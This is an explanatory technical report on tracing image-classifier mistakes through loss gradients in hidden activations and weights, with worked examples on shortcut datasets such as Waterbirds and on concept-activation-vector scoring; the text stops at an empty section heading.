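# Attributing Classifier Errors by Gradient Steps in Hidden Representations and in Weights

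## What does it mean to trace a classifier's error to something inside the network?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. People who run classifiers often need to know why a particular mistake happened. Error attribution is the attempt to trace the mistake to something specific in the picture, the network's internal activity, its weights or its training data.

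In practice, tracing an error is often guesswork. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) describes the common procedure as ad hoc, with somebody looking through many misclassified samples and guessing at the reasons. Gradient methods replace part of this guesswork with a calculation. They start from the loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answer was, and work out which small changes would have reduced it. An analyst can run that calculation on the network's hidden activity for a single picture or on its weights, and the two results mean different things.

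### From a picture to a loss

A network consists of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result (the bias) and passes everything through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that come out for a given input are the layer's activations. The nonlinear function that matters here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such function extra layers would add nothing, since, as the course notes *Neural Networks* show, two linear layers in a row collapse into one:

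$$(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2 = xW' + b'.$$

Now cut the network at one hidden layer. Call everything up to and including that layer $g$, and everything after it $h$. For an input $x$, the first part produces a vector of activations $a = g(x)$, the representation of $x$. The second part, the head, turns the representation into one score per class. The whole classifier is then

$$f(x) = h(g(x)), \quad \text{or} \quad f = h \circ g.$$

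The analyst decides where to cut the network. Abid and colleagues cut at the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, and call the two pieces the "bottom" and the "top". *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) cuts after the final ReLU, just before the classifier head. With a cut that late, $g$ does nearly all of the computation and $h$ does very little. An explanation in terms of $a$ can therefore show that the representation lacked something the head needed, but not why $g$ failed to produce it.

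The class scores, also called logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. In an example from the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, a picture's scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true class. The loss is about 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and about 2.3 if it shows a dog.

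The gradient of the loss with respect to some set of numbers is the list of its partial derivatives: how fast the loss rises as each number increases while the others stay put. It points in the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores has a very simple form,

$$\nabla_o L = \hat{y} - y,$$

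where $o$ is the vector of scores, $\hat{y}$ the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the picture above shows a dog, this comes to $(0.21,\ 0.69,\ -0.90)$. A step against it raises the dog score, and lowers the chicken score more than the cat score because chicken had taken more of the probability.

Backpropagation extends this from the scores to everything upstream by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, layer by layer, starting at the loss. To compute gradients for the weights inside $g$, it must first compute the gradient with respect to the representation $a$. Ordinary training therefore already computes this gradient, but uses it only to obtain the gradients for those earlier weights. Methods that attribute errors to the representation stop at $a$ and use its gradient directly.

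The analyst cares about the error but uses the gradient of the loss, because the error itself has no useful gradient. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest competing score. The answer is wrong when the margin is negative and right when it is positive. The error therefore jumps where the margin is zero and is constant on either side, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. The loss is a smooth substitute, but lowering it does not necessarily correct the error. In the example, raising the dog score from 0.3 to 1.5 lowers the loss from about 2.3 to about 1.3, yet the classifier still answers "chicken", now with probability 0.56.

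### Errors, groups and shortcuts

One has to sort errors by class before looking for a pattern in them. For a class $y$, a false negative is an input that belongs to $y$ but that the model assigns to another class, and a false positive is an input from another class that the model assigns to $y$. Every error is therefore a false negative for one class and a false positive for another. For example, a waterbird classified as a landbird is a false negative for "waterbird" and a false positive for "landbird". The distinction is still useful because a false negative leads one to look for support for the class that was missing, while a false positive leads one to look for support that should not have counted.

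Many of the errors researchers study come from shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines these as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In a classifier, the rule usually relies on an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't define the class. Vitry and colleagues call defining attributes, such as the shape of a digit, intrinsic. Researchers usually test on three datasets, and they know the shortcut in each one in advance.

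Colored MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits with colour added. The version in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, so it predicts the label better than the digit, which agrees 75% of the time. In the test set, colour agrees only 10% of the time. A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, where random guessing would score 50%. A network that received the same digits in greyscale scored about 73% on both. Vitry and colleagues use a different version with ten classes, each with its own colour, which matches the class 95% of the time in training, so results on the two versions are not interchangeable.

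Waterbirds comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

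The task for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender. Sagawa and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images.

Label and shortcut attribute together divide each of the last two datasets into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. It is useful because a high average can hide poor accuracy on one group. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 with standard training had 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The averages are this high partly because the paper weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about 1.2 points of average accuracy.

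Worst-group accuracy also has weaknesses. Some groups are so small that a few images can change the result. Vitry and colleagues note that the CelebA test split has 180 blond men against 9,767 women who are not blond, so misclassifying one more blond man lowers his group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. The result also depends on the makeup of each group. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds. It reports that one existing method, which had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, then lost about 34.7% of its worst-group performance.

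The standard models trained by Sagawa and colleagues classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Their failures appeared only on new images. Studying such a model's mistakes therefore requires labelled images that it never trained on. The method of Vitry and colleagues relies on a held-out set of this kind, with class labels but no record of background, colour or gender.

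### Explaining an output and explaining an error

Most methods for explaining a classifier identify what in the input or the representation supported its output. In a running example from Abid and colleagues, a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog. Such a method would list what supported "hunting dog", but Abid and colleagues want to know what would have led the model to "zebra". Their illustrative answer is that the stripes were too faint.

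The second kind of explanation needs the true label, and the arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Go back to the picture with probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network's output is fixed, and so is any explanation of why the chicken score was high. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores depends on what the picture really shows:

- cat: $(-0.79,\ 0.69,\ 0.10)$
- chicken: $(0.21,\ -0.31,\ 0.10)$
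- dog: $(0.21,\ 0.69,\ -0.90)$

These are three different sets of instructions for the same run of the network. In the chicken case there is no error, but the gradient still isn't zero because more confidence in the right answer would lower the loss further. A nonzero loss gradient therefore doesn't show that the network made a mistake, so we first have to check its answer against the label.

So a wrong label produces a wrong attribution. A gradient computed on a mislabelled image identifies changes that would have made the network give the wrong answer. Common benchmarks contain such labels. In the two-class Colored MNIST, a model that read every digit perfectly would still score only 75%, and all of its errors would come from flipped labels rather than a fault inside the network. Waterbirds also has enough label problems that a corrected version now circulates alongside the original.

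### Where an attribution can point

An error has several causes in the ordinary sense, and which one a method identifies depends on what it varies and what it holds fixed. The table uses the example of a waterbird pasted onto a bamboo background, which a classifier has labeled a landbird. The last column shows the kind of answer one might get if the classifier relies on the background.

| Place | What varies | Question | Possible answer |
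|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | The picture | Which parts of the picture raised the loss? | The bamboo behind the bird |
| Representation | The activations $a$ for this picture | What evidence would the present model have needed? | More activity in features that respond to open water |
| Weights | The model | How would the model have to change? | A weaker link from background features to the landbird score |
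| Training examples | The data, and through them the weights | Which examples made the model behave this way? | The many waterbirds on water and the very few on land |

All four answers can be true together, but they differ in how people can use them and what access they require. Pixels are easy to display, but a highlighted patch of bamboo doesn't show whether the greenness, the vertical lines or the leafy texture caused the error. Abid and colleagues cite earlier user studies in which people found such maps hard to interpret. Attribution to training examples normally requires the training set, which someone who has downloaded a finished model may not have. Attribution to the representation requires only the model and some labelled pictures. However, $a$ is a long list of unnamed numbers, so the raw gradient can't be interpreted until another method links directions in that space to properties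 such as "stripes" or "water".

The weights are the natural place to look for an error if the aim is to repair the network. Sagawa and colleagues give good reason to think that the Waterbirds errors lie in the weights, in the sense that different weights would have avoided many of them. They trained the same ResNet-50 architecture to minimise the loss of the worst group, stopping early so that it could not fit the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 60.0% for standard training, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.2%. The method required a group label for every training image and a full training run, and the result does not identify which weights caused any one mistake.

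Two of the four questions bear most directly on this report: what evidence would have led the present model to the correct answer, and how would the model have to change? A gradient probe addresses the first by moving one picture's representation against its loss gradient while the weights stay fixed. Vitry and colleagues describe it as sending the gradient to the activations "instead of updating weights". A weight update addresses the second by taking the same kind of step in the weights, which also changes how the model treats every later picture.

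Abid and colleagues open with two cases that show why a practitioner might want one or the other. A pathologist downloads a model that does badly on his slides, finds that their hues differ from those in the training data, and fixes the problem by preprocessing his images, without changing the model. A dermatologist shares a model with a colleague at another hospital, where it makes many mistakes, and discovers that the patients there differ in skin colour and age. Adjusting the photographs would not be a decent remedy, so she has to extend her training set and change the model.

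Evidence that would have corrected a model's error may still be bad evidence. For the waterbird on bamboo, a strip of sea might have been enough to produce the right label, but the model would still have been relying on the background. A weight update computed from the same picture could weaken that reliance, or it could just raise the waterbird score for every picture, including those of landbirds, because the update also changes that score's bias.

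## What does a step along the loss gradient in a hidden layer measure?

In symbols, a gradient probe replaces a picture's representation $a$ with

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L .$$

The positive number $d$ sets how far the probe goes. To predict what this does to the loss, treat the loss as linear close to $a$. For any small change $\delta$ we then have

$$L(a+\delta) \approx L(a) + \nabla_a L \cdot \delta ,$$

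and putting in $\delta = -d\,\nabla_a L$ gives

$$L(a') - L(a) \approx -d\,\|\nabla_a L\|^2 .$$

The squared length of any nonzero gradient is positive, so the predicted change is a fall in the loss. This is a first-order estimate that ignores curvature, so it is inaccurate over a finite step.

Many other directions would also lower the loss, but a step opposite to the gradient has the largest predicted fall of any step of the same length. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) shows this using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any $\delta$ of length 1, $\nabla_a L \cdot \delta$ can't fall below $-\|\nabla_a L\|$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points exactly opposite to the gradient. Which step has the largest predicted fall therefore depends on how we choose to measure length in the space of activations.

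### The gradient for a linear head

When the cut comes late in the network, the head is often a single linear layer, $o = Va + c$. The matrix $V$ has one row per class. Write $v_k$ for the row of class $k$, $p$ for the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ for the one-hot vector with a 1 at the true class $y$. The gradient with respect to the scores is $p - e_y$, as before. Activation $a_j$ affects the score of class $k$ at the rate $V_{kj}$, so the chain rule gives

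$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = \sum_k V_{kj}\,(p_k - [k = y]), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_a L = V^\top (p - e_y),$$

where $[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise.

A made-up bird classifier shows this with actual numbers. It has two activations, bird shape and water background, both of which follow a ReLU and so can't be negative. A higher shape value means that the bird looks more like a waterbird. The landbird score is fixed at 0, and the waterbird score equals the margin

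$$m = \text{shape} + 2\cdot\text{background} - 2 ,$$

so the rows of $V$ are $(1, 2)$ for waterbird and $(0, 0)$ for landbird. The softmax then gives $P(\text{waterbird}) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

Now take a waterbird on land, with $a = (1.5,\ 0)$. Its margin is $-0.5$, the probability of "waterbird" is 0.378 and the loss is 0.974. The classifier answers "landbird", which makes this picture a false negative for waterbird. The vector $p - e_y$ is $(-0.622,\ 0.622)$, and multiplying by $V^\top$ gives

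$$\nabla_a L = -0.622 \times (1,\ 2) = (-0.622,\ -1.245).$$

A probe with $d = 0.5$ moves the representation to $a' = (1.81,\ 0.62)$. The margin becomes 1.06, the probability 0.742 and the loss 0.298, so the classifier would now get the bird right. The loss falls by 0.676, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.969. The probe raises background twice as much as shape because background has twice the weight in the head. Any $d$ above about 0.16 would have flipped the answer.

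With two classes and a linear head, the gradient for every waterbird is $-(1 - P(\text{waterbird}))\,(1, 2)$, so only its length depends on the picture. The larger increase in background therefore doesn't show that this picture lacked water. Suppose that reeds hide most of a second waterbird, this time on a pond, so that $a = (0,\ 0.75)$. The margin is again $-0.5$, and the gradient is again $(-0.622,\ -1.245)$. This second picture has water and lacks a visible bird, yet the probe still raises background twice as much as shape.

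The same holds in real networks of this form. A standard ResNet has only an averaging step and one linear layer after its final ReLU, where Vitry and colleagues place their probe. On Waterbirds, all false negatives for one class therefore share a single gradient direction, opposite to that of all false positives. Vitry and colleagues expect false negatives to reveal a shortcut because a false negative is an image that belongs to the class, so it probably has the defining attributes already and is more likely to be missing the shortcut. That is a sensible guess about where the errors lie in representation space, but it doesn't follow from the gradient alone, and the bird in the reeds is a counterexample.

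### Loss gradient against class-score gradient

Many explanation methods use the gradient of one class score, $\nabla_a o_y$, instead of the loss gradient. For a linear head this is just the row $v_y$. To see the difference, rearrange the loss gradient:

$$-\nabla_a L = v_y - \sum_k p_k v_k = (1 - p_y)\Big(v_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \alpha_k v_k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}.$$

The bracket is the true class's row minus the average of the other classes' rows, weighted by their probabilities. The picture in the previous section had probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. If the true label is again dog, the probe moves along $v_{\text{dog}} - 0.23\,v_{\text{cat}} - 0.77\,v_{\text{chicken}}$. An activation that supports all three animals equally cancels out. The factor $1 - p_y$ in front shrinks the whole gradient as the true class's probability rises.

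*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proposed this weighted contrast as an explanation method and proved that, for gradients, it is equivalent to explaining the softmax probability instead of the score. The paper compares it with two simpler contrasts. One subtracts the unweighted average of all other classes, which on a 200-species dataset is dominated by species with little predicted probability. The other subtracts only the highest-scoring other class.

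A deeper problem with the class-score gradient is that it can change when the classifier's predictions don't. In the bird classifier, both classes are birds, so a network might well let the shape activation raise both scores. If we add $2\cdot\text{shape}$ to each, the waterbird score becomes $3\cdot\text{shape} + 2\cdot\text{background} - 2$ and the landbird score becomes $2\cdot\text{shape}$. The margin, probabilities and loss stay the same for every picture, but the gradient of the waterbird score changes from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$, so shape now looks like the more important activation. The loss gradient doesn't change, because adding a vector $u$ to every row of $V$ adds $u \sum_k (p_k - [k=y])$ to it, and that sum is zero since the probabilities sum to 1.

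Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this point for whole networks and gradients at the input. Adding the same function of the input to every class score can give the score gradients an arbitrary structure without changing the classifier's behavior. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, a method that averages a gradient over each activation map and combines the maps into a heatmap, using the averages as weights. An altered classifier produced a radically different heatmap for a soccer ball when the gradient came from the scores, but the heatmap was unchanged when the gradient came from the softmax outputs. According to Oh and Noh's *Beyond Softmax*, most methods in the Grad-CAM family still have this distortion.

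The difference also matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. Wang and Wang tested nine image networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, by nudging the pixels along each kind of gradient. The weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy more than the alternatives did, whereas raising the class score didn't reliably raise either. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code and found the same pattern, although they had to correct an equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the nudges had been three times as large as reported. Both tests took steps in pixels, but the contrast enters at the class scores, and backpropagation carries it to any layer.

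One of Wang and Wang's pictures is a similar case to our false negative. It shows a black-footed albatross that the network labelled a northern fulmar, with probability 0.731 for fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. They blurred the regions that each heatmap marked as evidence against "albatross", which should raise the albatross probability. With ordinary Grad-CAM it fell below 0.05, because most of the bird's body supported both species. With the contrastive version it rose to 0.835. Wang and Wang chose this picture, but their averages show the same pattern. For pictures with a serious runner-up species, they kept only the regions that supported the runner-up and measured its share of the top two species' combined probability. That share rose from 0.290 to 0.450 with class-score attributions and to 0.749 with contrastive ones. Eriksson and colleagues got 0.560 and 0.738 from a starting point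 of 0.288, so they also found an advantage for contrastive attributions, but a smaller one. They could not reproduce the heatmaps' appearance.

An analyst can also choose which class to use in the loss. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the loss gradient to explain why a network predicted class $P$ rather than some other class $Q$. To attribute an error, the analyst sets $Q$ to the true label.

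The loss gradient still does not uniquely characterize what a classifier does. Srinivas and Fleuret add that two models with almost the same loss values can have very different loss gradients, because a small ripple in a function can have a steep slope.

### Four quantities that people call "the gradient"

Papers on attribution use several related calculations, whose results differ most for features that are absent. In the table, the directional derivative is taken at the waterbird on land, in the direction of a clear waterbird on water at $(2, 1)$, a displacement of $(0.5, 1)$. The last row shows the actual change in loss when one activation moves by its share of the $d = 0.5$ probe and the other is held fixed.

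| Quantity | Calculation | Shape, now 1.5 | Background, now 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $\partial L/\partial a_j$ | −0.622 | −1.245 |
| Gradient times activation | $a_j\,\partial L/\partial a_j$ | −0.934 | 0 |
| Directional derivative, by activation | $u_j\,\partial L/\partial a_j$ | −0.311 | −1.245 |
| Finite step | $L(\text{after}) - L(\text{before})$ | −0.182 | −0.586 |

The plain gradient measures how fast the loss would change with each activation, whether or not that activation is currently present. It gives a large value to the missing background.

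Gradient times activation estimates how much the current amount of a feature affects the loss. In our example, the estimated increase in loss from removing the shape activation is about 0.934, and the actual increase is 1.153. The estimate is zero for an absent feature, such as water, however steep the slope. The method is therefore reasonable for finding what supported an answer but poor for explaining a false negative, where the analyst wants to know what was missing.

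A remedy is to measure activations from a reference point other than zero. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, used there on language models, as the gradient multiplied by the difference between an activation and its value on a comparison input. With a waterbird on water as the comparison, where background is 1, the missing water gets $(0 - 1)\times(-1.245) = +1.245$, meaning that the absence of water raised the loss by about that much. The answer now depends on the choice of comparison picture.

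Zero was also a comparison point, and it isn't always neutral. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that computed the same function of handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but their maps of gradient times input differed. After a ReLU, an activation of zero at least clearly means that the unit is off.

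The analyst chooses the direction $u$ for a directional derivative. The derivative is the limit of $(L(a + \epsilon u) - L(a))/\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, and equals $\nabla_a L \cdot u$. In the table, the two parts add up to −1.556. The derivative can give weight to an absent feature if $u$ includes that feature. If $u$ changes only bird shape, the result does not include the background.

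The finite step involves no approximation because we rerun the head on the altered activations. For our bird, it also shows a difference between shape and background that is less clear from the slopes. Applying only shape's share of the probe leaves the margin at −0.19 and the answer wrong, while applying only background's share brings the margin to 0.74 and corrects the answer.

In a real network, the gradient for an absent feature depends on whether it is taken just before or just after the ReLU. Just after the ReLU, a unit that is off can still have a large gradient, because turning it on would change the head's output. Just before the ReLU, a unit with negative input has a gradient of exactly zero, because a tiny increase wouldn't turn it on. An analyst who probes there will miss much of the evidence about absent features. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (Ollivier, 2013) uses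 separate symbols for the two gradients, which differ by a factor equal to the slope of the nonlinear function.

A probe can also push activations below zero, which is impossible after a ReLU. For example, a landbird on land with a waterbird-like shape might have $a = (2.5,\ 0)$. Its margin is $+0.5$, so it is a false positive for waterbird. A probe with $d = 0.5$ lowers shape to 2.19 and background to −0.62, and the margin falls to −1.06, which corrects the answer. Vitry and colleagues make the altered activations non-negative after the step. If we do that here, the margin only falls to 0.19, and the classifier still labels the bird a waterbird. Most of the original fall in the margin came from lowering background below zero, even though the picture had no water to remove.

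The length of the step also affects what it measures. Vitry and colleagues use $d = 2\times10^4$, having found on Colored MNIST that their shortcut score became more reliable as the step grew and then levelled off. In the bird classifier, a step of that size would raise the background activation to nearly 25,000. Unless the gradients in a real network are tiny, the original activations hardly matter after such a step, and the result mainly shows which activations the gradient would increase and which it would push to zero. That may be fine for detecting which features the head favours, but the step is no longer a small change to the picture's evidence, and the formula $-d\|\nabla_a L\|^2$ does not usefully estimate its effect on the loss.

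### The direction depends on the units

So far the probe has favoured background by two to one. Now suppose that the network records background on a scale with numbers twice as large, so that $\beta = 2\cdot\text{background}$, and that the head halves the corresponding weight:

$$m = \text{shape} + \beta - 2 .$$

The classifier's probabilities are unchanged for every picture. But for the waterbird on land, the gradient with respect to $(\text{shape}, \beta)$ is $(-0.622,\ -0.622)$, so the probe raises both numbers equally. Converting back to the old units halves the change in background, so the probe now raises shape twice as much as background, which reverses the original conclusion.

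A ReLU satisfies $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. In any ReLU network, we can therefore multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's outputs. But a gradient step then moves that unit $1/c^2$ times as far, measured in its original units, because the gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$ and converting back to the original units divides by $c$ again. Adding a constant to all the class scores leaves the loss gradient unchanged, but rescaling a hidden unit does not.

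Unlike the gradient alone, gradient times activation doesn't change under rescaling, because the activation grows by $c$ as the gradient shrinks by $c$. It does change when the zero point moves. A directional derivative along the displacement between two real images' activations doesn't change in either case, because the displacement scales with the activations and a shift in the zero point cancels out of it.

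Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate the underlying problem with a hiker who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, the same rule produces a different route up the same mountain. Partial derivatives define a direction of steepest descent only once we choose how to measure distance. The hiker can use physical distance along the ground, but a layer of activations has no equivalent measure.

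Standardising the activations, for example by dividing each by its typical size, is often worth doing because it makes "one unit" mean something like "a typical amount of variation". But Surace and colleagues point out that this replaces an arbitrary scale with an arbitrary normalising constant. The typical variation depends on the set of pictures used to measure it, so a given amount of water would count as a larger change if the set had very little water in it.

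### What a layer and a norm commit one to

A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a change. Suppose that a symmetric, positive-definite matrix $A$ defines it through $\|\delta\|_A^2 = \delta^\top A\,\delta$. The steepest step is then

$$a' = a - d\,A^{-1}\nabla_a L ,$$

a result that *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states for gradient descent in general. The ordinary probe is the case where $A$ is the identity matrix. Ollivier gives a helpful way to read it: for small $d$, the step goes to the point that minimises

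$$L(a') + \frac{1}{2d}\|a' - a\|^2 .$$

The second term penalizes movement, and the norm determines how large the penalty is in each direction. Our original probe penalized a one-unit change in water as much as a one-unit change in bird shape. Nothing in the picture or in the classifier's outputs justified penalizing them equally.

Other familiar norms give different steps, even with the units held fixed. If the limit applies to the largest single change, the steepest step raises shape and background by equal amounts, because only the signs of the gradient matter. Wang and Wang's small changes to the pixels were of this kind. If the limit applies to the sum of the changes, the step changes only background. An analyst might also want a norm that treats combinations of changes as smaller when they often occur together in the data, which is possible by using the covariance matrix of the activations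 as $A^{-1}$. If shape and background each had a variance of 1 and their correlation were 0.8, the step would change them in the proportion 2.6 to 2.8, almost evenly. This norm avoids unusual combinations of activations, but where birds and backgrounds usually go together, it mixes the shortcut with the real evidence that the analyst wanted to separate from it.

Ollivier builds norms for training that depend on what a network does and not on how it stores its numbers, so they don't change under rescaling. For our two-class head, such a norm doesn't help us choose between shape and background. If we measure a change only by its effect on the output probabilities, adding two units of shape is the same change as adding one unit of background, because both raise the margin by 2. Any claim that the error was "more about background" must therefore rest on something other than the output probabilities.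 In a layer of 512 activations, the size of ResNet-18's second-to-last layer, a full choice of $A$ has $512 \times 513 / 2 = 131{,}328$ free entries.

Choosing a layer is a choice of norm as well, although it rarely looks like one. Let an earlier layer hold activations $u$, let $a = q(u)$, and write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $a$ with respect to $u$. The chain rule gives $\nabla_u L = J^\top \nabla_a L$. A probe in the earlier layer therefore produces, to first order, the following change in the later one:

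$$\Delta a \approx -d\,J J^\top \nabla_a L .$$

To first order, a gradient step in an earlier layer changes the activations $a$ in the direction of steepest descent under a norm with matrix $A$, where $A^{-1} = J J^\top$ and $J$ is the Jacobian of $a$ with respect to that layer. This holds whenever $J J^\top$ has an inverse. Changes to features that the intervening layers can easily alter have a small length under this norm, so the step favors them. Two analysts who probe the same error at different depths may therefore rank shape and background differently without either having made a mistake.

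With a late cut and a linear head, the gradient is easy to read, but its direction depends almost entirely on the head's weights, as in the example of the bird in the reeds. With an earlier cut, the head is nonlinear and $J$ varies from picture to picture, so the direction can reflect what is in the particular image. However, the slopes can then change quickly as the probe moves, and the activations may correspond less closely to anything a person would recognise.

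At any depth, the ordinary probe treats the activations as independently adjustable. It can add water while leaving the bird unchanged, whether or not any photograph would produce the resulting representation $a'$. This is easy to accept in the bird classifier, because one can paste a bird onto the sea, but in a layer of several hundred unnamed activations there may be no picture that produces $a'$.

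## How is a gradient turned into a statement about named concepts?

To interpret a loss gradient in terms of named concepts, we need concept directions, which are vectors in representation space that each represent a property such as "stripes" or "water". Given a concept direction $v$, the directional derivative $\nabla_a L \cdot v$ is trivial to compute, but it is hard to find a $v$ that accurately represents the property it is named after.

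### From example pictures to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the most widely used method. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

1. She collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
2. She runs both sets through $g$ and records their activations at the chosen layer.
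3. She fits a linear classifier that tells the two sets of activations apart, with $w\cdot a + b > 0$ for the striped ones.
4. She takes $w$, which is at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and scales it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
5. For each zebra picture, she computes the derivative of the zebra score along it:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla_a o_k\cdot v .$$

The example pictures need not come from the training data. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to find that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

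The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of a class's pictures for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means a small move towards stripes would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures. The TCAV score uses only the sign of $S_k(x)$, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

This is a problem when the head is linear. In the bird classifier, the waterbird score has the gradient $(1, 2)$ for every picture, so $S_k$ is the same for all of them and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For this reason, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) left the last hidden layer out of a comparison in *Concept Gradient*. An analyst who splits the network at that layer should report the derivative itself.

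Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV against different random sets, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They also correct the significance threshold for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test removed it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors.

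A small effect can pass the test. If 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the t-statistic is about 3.4, which is clearly significant.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a problem where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how reliably the captions matched the class, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely tracked the results. Fifty people who looked at pixel heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

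### Scoring the mistakes

TCAV describes a class, including all the pictures that the network gets right. To describe errors, we can keep the concept direction, replace the class score with the loss, and use only misclassified pictures:

$$E_v(x) = -\nabla_a L\cdot v .$$

With a linear head, the formula from the previous section gives

$$E_v(x) = (1-p_y)\Big(v_y\cdot v-\sum_{k\neq y}\alpha_k\,v_k\cdot v\Big),$$

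where $v_k$ is still the head's row for class $k$. The bracket compares how much the concept supports the true class with how much it supports the others.

A medical example in Kim and colleagues shows why the comparison matters. Their network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often mistook level 1 for level 2. TCAV gave aneurysms, which are more typical of level 2, a fairly high score for level 1, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give aneurysms less weight for level 1. But suppose the aneurysm direction raises the level-1 score at a rate of 1 and the level-2 score at a rate of 3. The TCAV score for level 1 is then positive, but $E_v$ for a level-1 eye mistaken for level 2 is negative, since $1-3=-2$, so more aneurysms would make the mistake worse. Reducing their weight in the level-1 score alone would also make it worse, because level-1 eyes with aneurysms would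 lose some support for the correct grade. The TCAV score for level 1 can't distinguish this case from one with the two rates reversed, because it is positive in both.

A positive $E_v$ means that a small increase in the concept, with everything at right angles to $v$ held fixed, would lower the loss. The concept therefore counts as evidence for the true class over its competitors in the current model. For the waterbird on land, $E_v$ is 1.245 for the water direction $(0,1)$ and 0.622 for the shape direction $(1,0)$.

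A positive $E_v$ doesn't show that the concept was missing from the picture, as with the bird hidden by reeds, and a negative value doesn't show that it was present. It helps to report the concept classifier's output, $w\cdot a+b$, next to the derivative. A positive $E_v$ with a low output is at least consistent with missing evidence.

Values of $E_v$ can cancel in an average over all errors, so one has to average separately for each pair of true and predicted class. For example, the waterbird on land and the misclassified landbird have water values of 1.245 and $-1.245$, which average to zero. Computing $E_v$ for correct answers also gives a useful baseline, since a clear waterbird on water, at $(2,1)$, has a water value of 0.238, the same sign as the misclassified waterbird.

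### Non-linear concepts, finite steps and regions

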